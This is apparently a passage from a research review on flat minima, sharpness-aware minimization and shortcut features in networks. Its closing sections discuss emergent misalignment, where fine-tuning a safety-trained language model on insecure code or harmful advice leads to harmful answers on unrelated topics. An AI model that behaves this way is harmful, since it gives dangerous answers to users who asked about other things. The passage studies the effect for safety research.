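| Mean accuracy | Larger basin | Smaller basin, 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 30.1 | 9.6 |

The best model in the smaller basin scored only about 16% on lexical overlap. Models in this basin largely ignored word order. Models in the larger one were more sensitive to sentence structure, but 30% is still well below the 50% that guessing would give on these pairs. On the constituent part of HANS, though, the models that did well tended to come from the smaller basin, probably because a model that ignores sentence structure can't be misled by it.

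Juneja and colleagues checked whether the models that relied on word overlap had sharper minima. They did not find that sharpness predicted accuracy on lexical overlap well, and a model's position relative to the two clusters predicted it far better. Their sharpness measure lets each weight w move by up to 0.00001 × (|w| + 1). Most of BERT's weights are much smaller than 1, so this measure is close to ordinary sharpness and has the same rescaling problem. But adaptive sharpness did no better in the BERT models that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested.

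So the loss surface did contain information about OOD behavior here, but in the barriers between models rather than the steepness around each one. The clusters were also related to HANS accuracy when Juneja and colleagues used only the training loss. Someone with many copies of a model could sort them into basins without target data, then test a few from each basin on the new domain. The barriers alone would not show which basin to choose, but MNLI accuracy gives some indication, since all 12 models in the smaller basin were at least one standard deviation below the other basin's mean.

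It is less clear how widely these basins occur. On a duplicate-question task, the two clusters differed by only 1.2 points under shift (F1 scores of 43.6 and 42.4), and they were easier to tell apart on ordinary test data. On a grammar task, one model of 48 stood apart, and it was the best under shift. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, did much better on lexical overlap and formed no clear clusters. Training the classification head first, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, removed most of the separation in BERT.

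Juneja and colleagues agree with Scimeca and colleagues that different rules occupy different regions, but disagree that flatness distinguishes them. Their results may differ because they studied different rules. In Scimeca and colleagues' work, orientation took over 200 times as many parameters to learn as color. Juneja and colleagues compared ignoring word order with relying on sentence fragments, which are both fairly simple shortcuts. Flatness might distinguish a very simple rule from a very complicated one, but not two shortcuts of similar complexity.

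### What SAM does to the features

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, report that SAM helps a network learn harder features that ordinary training (SGD) neglects. If simple cues lie in flatter regions, SAM should instead push networks toward those cues.

They used datasets with two features, both related to the label in training. After training a network, they fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to its internal representation using balanced data in which the two features were unrelated. The probe's error shows how well the network represents each feature. The "hard" feature is the one with the higher probe error when the network is trained with SGD.

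| Dataset | Easy feature | SGD error | SAM error | Hard feature | SGD error | SAM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color | 10.9 | 8.7 | Gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 11.7 | 7.8 | Background | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | Object | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit | 5.8 | 0.3 | Clothing | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM lowered the error for the hard feature on every dataset, but the reductions on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST were small compared with the variation across four seeds.

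SAM sometimes improves misleading features as well as useful ones. The misleading cue is gender in CelebA, where the task is to predict hair color, and background in Waterbirds, where the task is to predict the type of bird. SAM made the network represent both cues better, and its largest gain in the table, 5.8 points, was for gender. SAM seems to strengthen whichever feature the network has learned less well, whether or not that feature would survive a shift.

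Springer and colleagues trace the effect to SAM's uphill step, which weakens well-learned features the most. Suppose a network's last layer gives both features a weight of 1, and an image with label 1 has values of 2.4 for the easy feature and 0.7 for the hard one. Its score is 3.1, so the network is already confident, and under SGD the image's influence on the next update is only 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a radius of 0.5, SAM's uphill step in the last layer lowers the weights to 0.52 and 0.86. This has two consequences:

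1. The score falls to 1.85, which raises the image's influence to 0.136. The network keeps learning from images that the easy feature already explains.
2. The hard feature's weight is now 1.65 times that of the easy one, so the update favors the part of the network that computes the hard feature.

In an artificial task with a simple linear feature and a hard spiral one, each effect alone improved the spiral feature by a similar amount, and together they matched SAM's result. On CelebA and Waterbirds, Springer and colleagues confirmed the first effect but could not measure the second.

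Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, prove a related result for a two-layer network with a fast and a slow feature. Early in training, the network learns the two features more evenly with SAM than with gradient descent, although with both methods it learns only the fast feature at first. They also prove that strengthening the slow feature in the data by the right amount makes a gradient descent step point in the same direction as a SAM step. In practice, they repeat the examples that the network is slow to learn, which improved in-distribution test accuracy. More balanced learning therefore doesn't require an optimizer designed to find flat minima.

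Neither explanation depends on the flatness of the final solution. SAM could improve the features by changing the updates, and reach a flatter minimum as a separate effect. This would help explain why perturbing only the normalization layers worked as well as full SAM in Schapiro and Zhao's experiments. In the artificial task, Springer and colleagues also perturbed only part of the network, the last layer.

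A good probe result also does not mean that the original classifier uses the feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that an easy misleading feature slows the learning of the true one in a two-layer ReLU network. In its experiments, the network kept the misleading feature after learning the true one, and could hold the two in separate groups of neurons. The network's output then depends on how much weight the last layer gives to each feature.

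The DomainBed results of Springer and colleagues have the same limitation, because they trained the probe on labeled images from the target domain. SAM did better than SGD on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome (74.5% against 71.6% on OfficeHome's clipart, for example). These results show that SAM's features are a better starting point for adapting to a new domain, which is a different task from performing well there without adaptation.

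The conflict with Scimeca and colleagues may therefore be smaller than it looks. In the cow and camel model, the flattest solution by the adaptive measure mixed both rules. Training for flatness could make a network use the harder feature somewhat more, even if it still relies mostly on the easier one. Whether this helps under a shift depends on how much more the network uses the harder feature, and a quarter was not enough in the example.

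### Broad and narrow misalignment

Harmful fine-tuning can also teach a model an unwanted rule that carries over to new inputs. When developers fine-tune a safety-trained language model on insecure code, it can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this and called it emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

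A model could fit the medical data with a narrow rule, such as giving bad advice about medicine, or a broad one, such as giving harmful answers in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the broad solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

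If stability means that the training loss stays low when the weights change slightly, then it is close to flatness, and the broad solution is the flatter one. This would fit the usual argument for flat minima well, since the behavior learned on the training data carries over to new topics, but that behavior is harmful. Flatness could then indicate which rule training favors, and which rule extends to new inputs, without being evidence that the rule is desirable.

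This may not be a clean comparison of sharpness. Ordinary fine-tuning on such data tends to produce the broad solution, so reaching a narrow one takes an added constraint or more data, as it did for the orientation networks of Scimeca and colleagues. A constrained solution may not be a minimum of the loss on the harmful data. A small perturbation would then partly measure the slope left by the constraint, and the narrow solution would look unstable for a reason unrelated to the width of its basin.

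Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrow solutions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, including several that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. No run combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly less misalignment on other topics, and the largest difference between runs shrank as they added test questions. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the harmful data better were also more broadly misaligned.

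These results agree with the idea that training favors the broad solution. However, the schedule test covered one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure sharpness. They note that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that all produce broad misalignment.

A more basic objection is that the "broad" solution may not be a single general rule. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on up to four harmful datasets and tested them on 822 varied prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before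 fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because Li and colleagues picked the best layer for each model and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. Still, the distance gives a separate prediction for each prompt, whereas sharpness is a single number for the whole network. One can also compute the distance before any fine-tuning.

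The breadth of the misalignment also depends on the format of the data. When Li and colleagues compared conversational and code versions of the same content, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. They also extracted the direction in each model's internal activations that was most associated with harmful answers. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). So even if the broad solution is more stable on advice data, it might not be on code.

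*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the misalignment more brittle than earlier work had implied. A few harmless examples appeared to undo it largely because the harmless and harmful answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Further training can thus easily undo a solution even if its loss barely changes under random perturbations of the weights, so one kind of stability is not evidence of the other.
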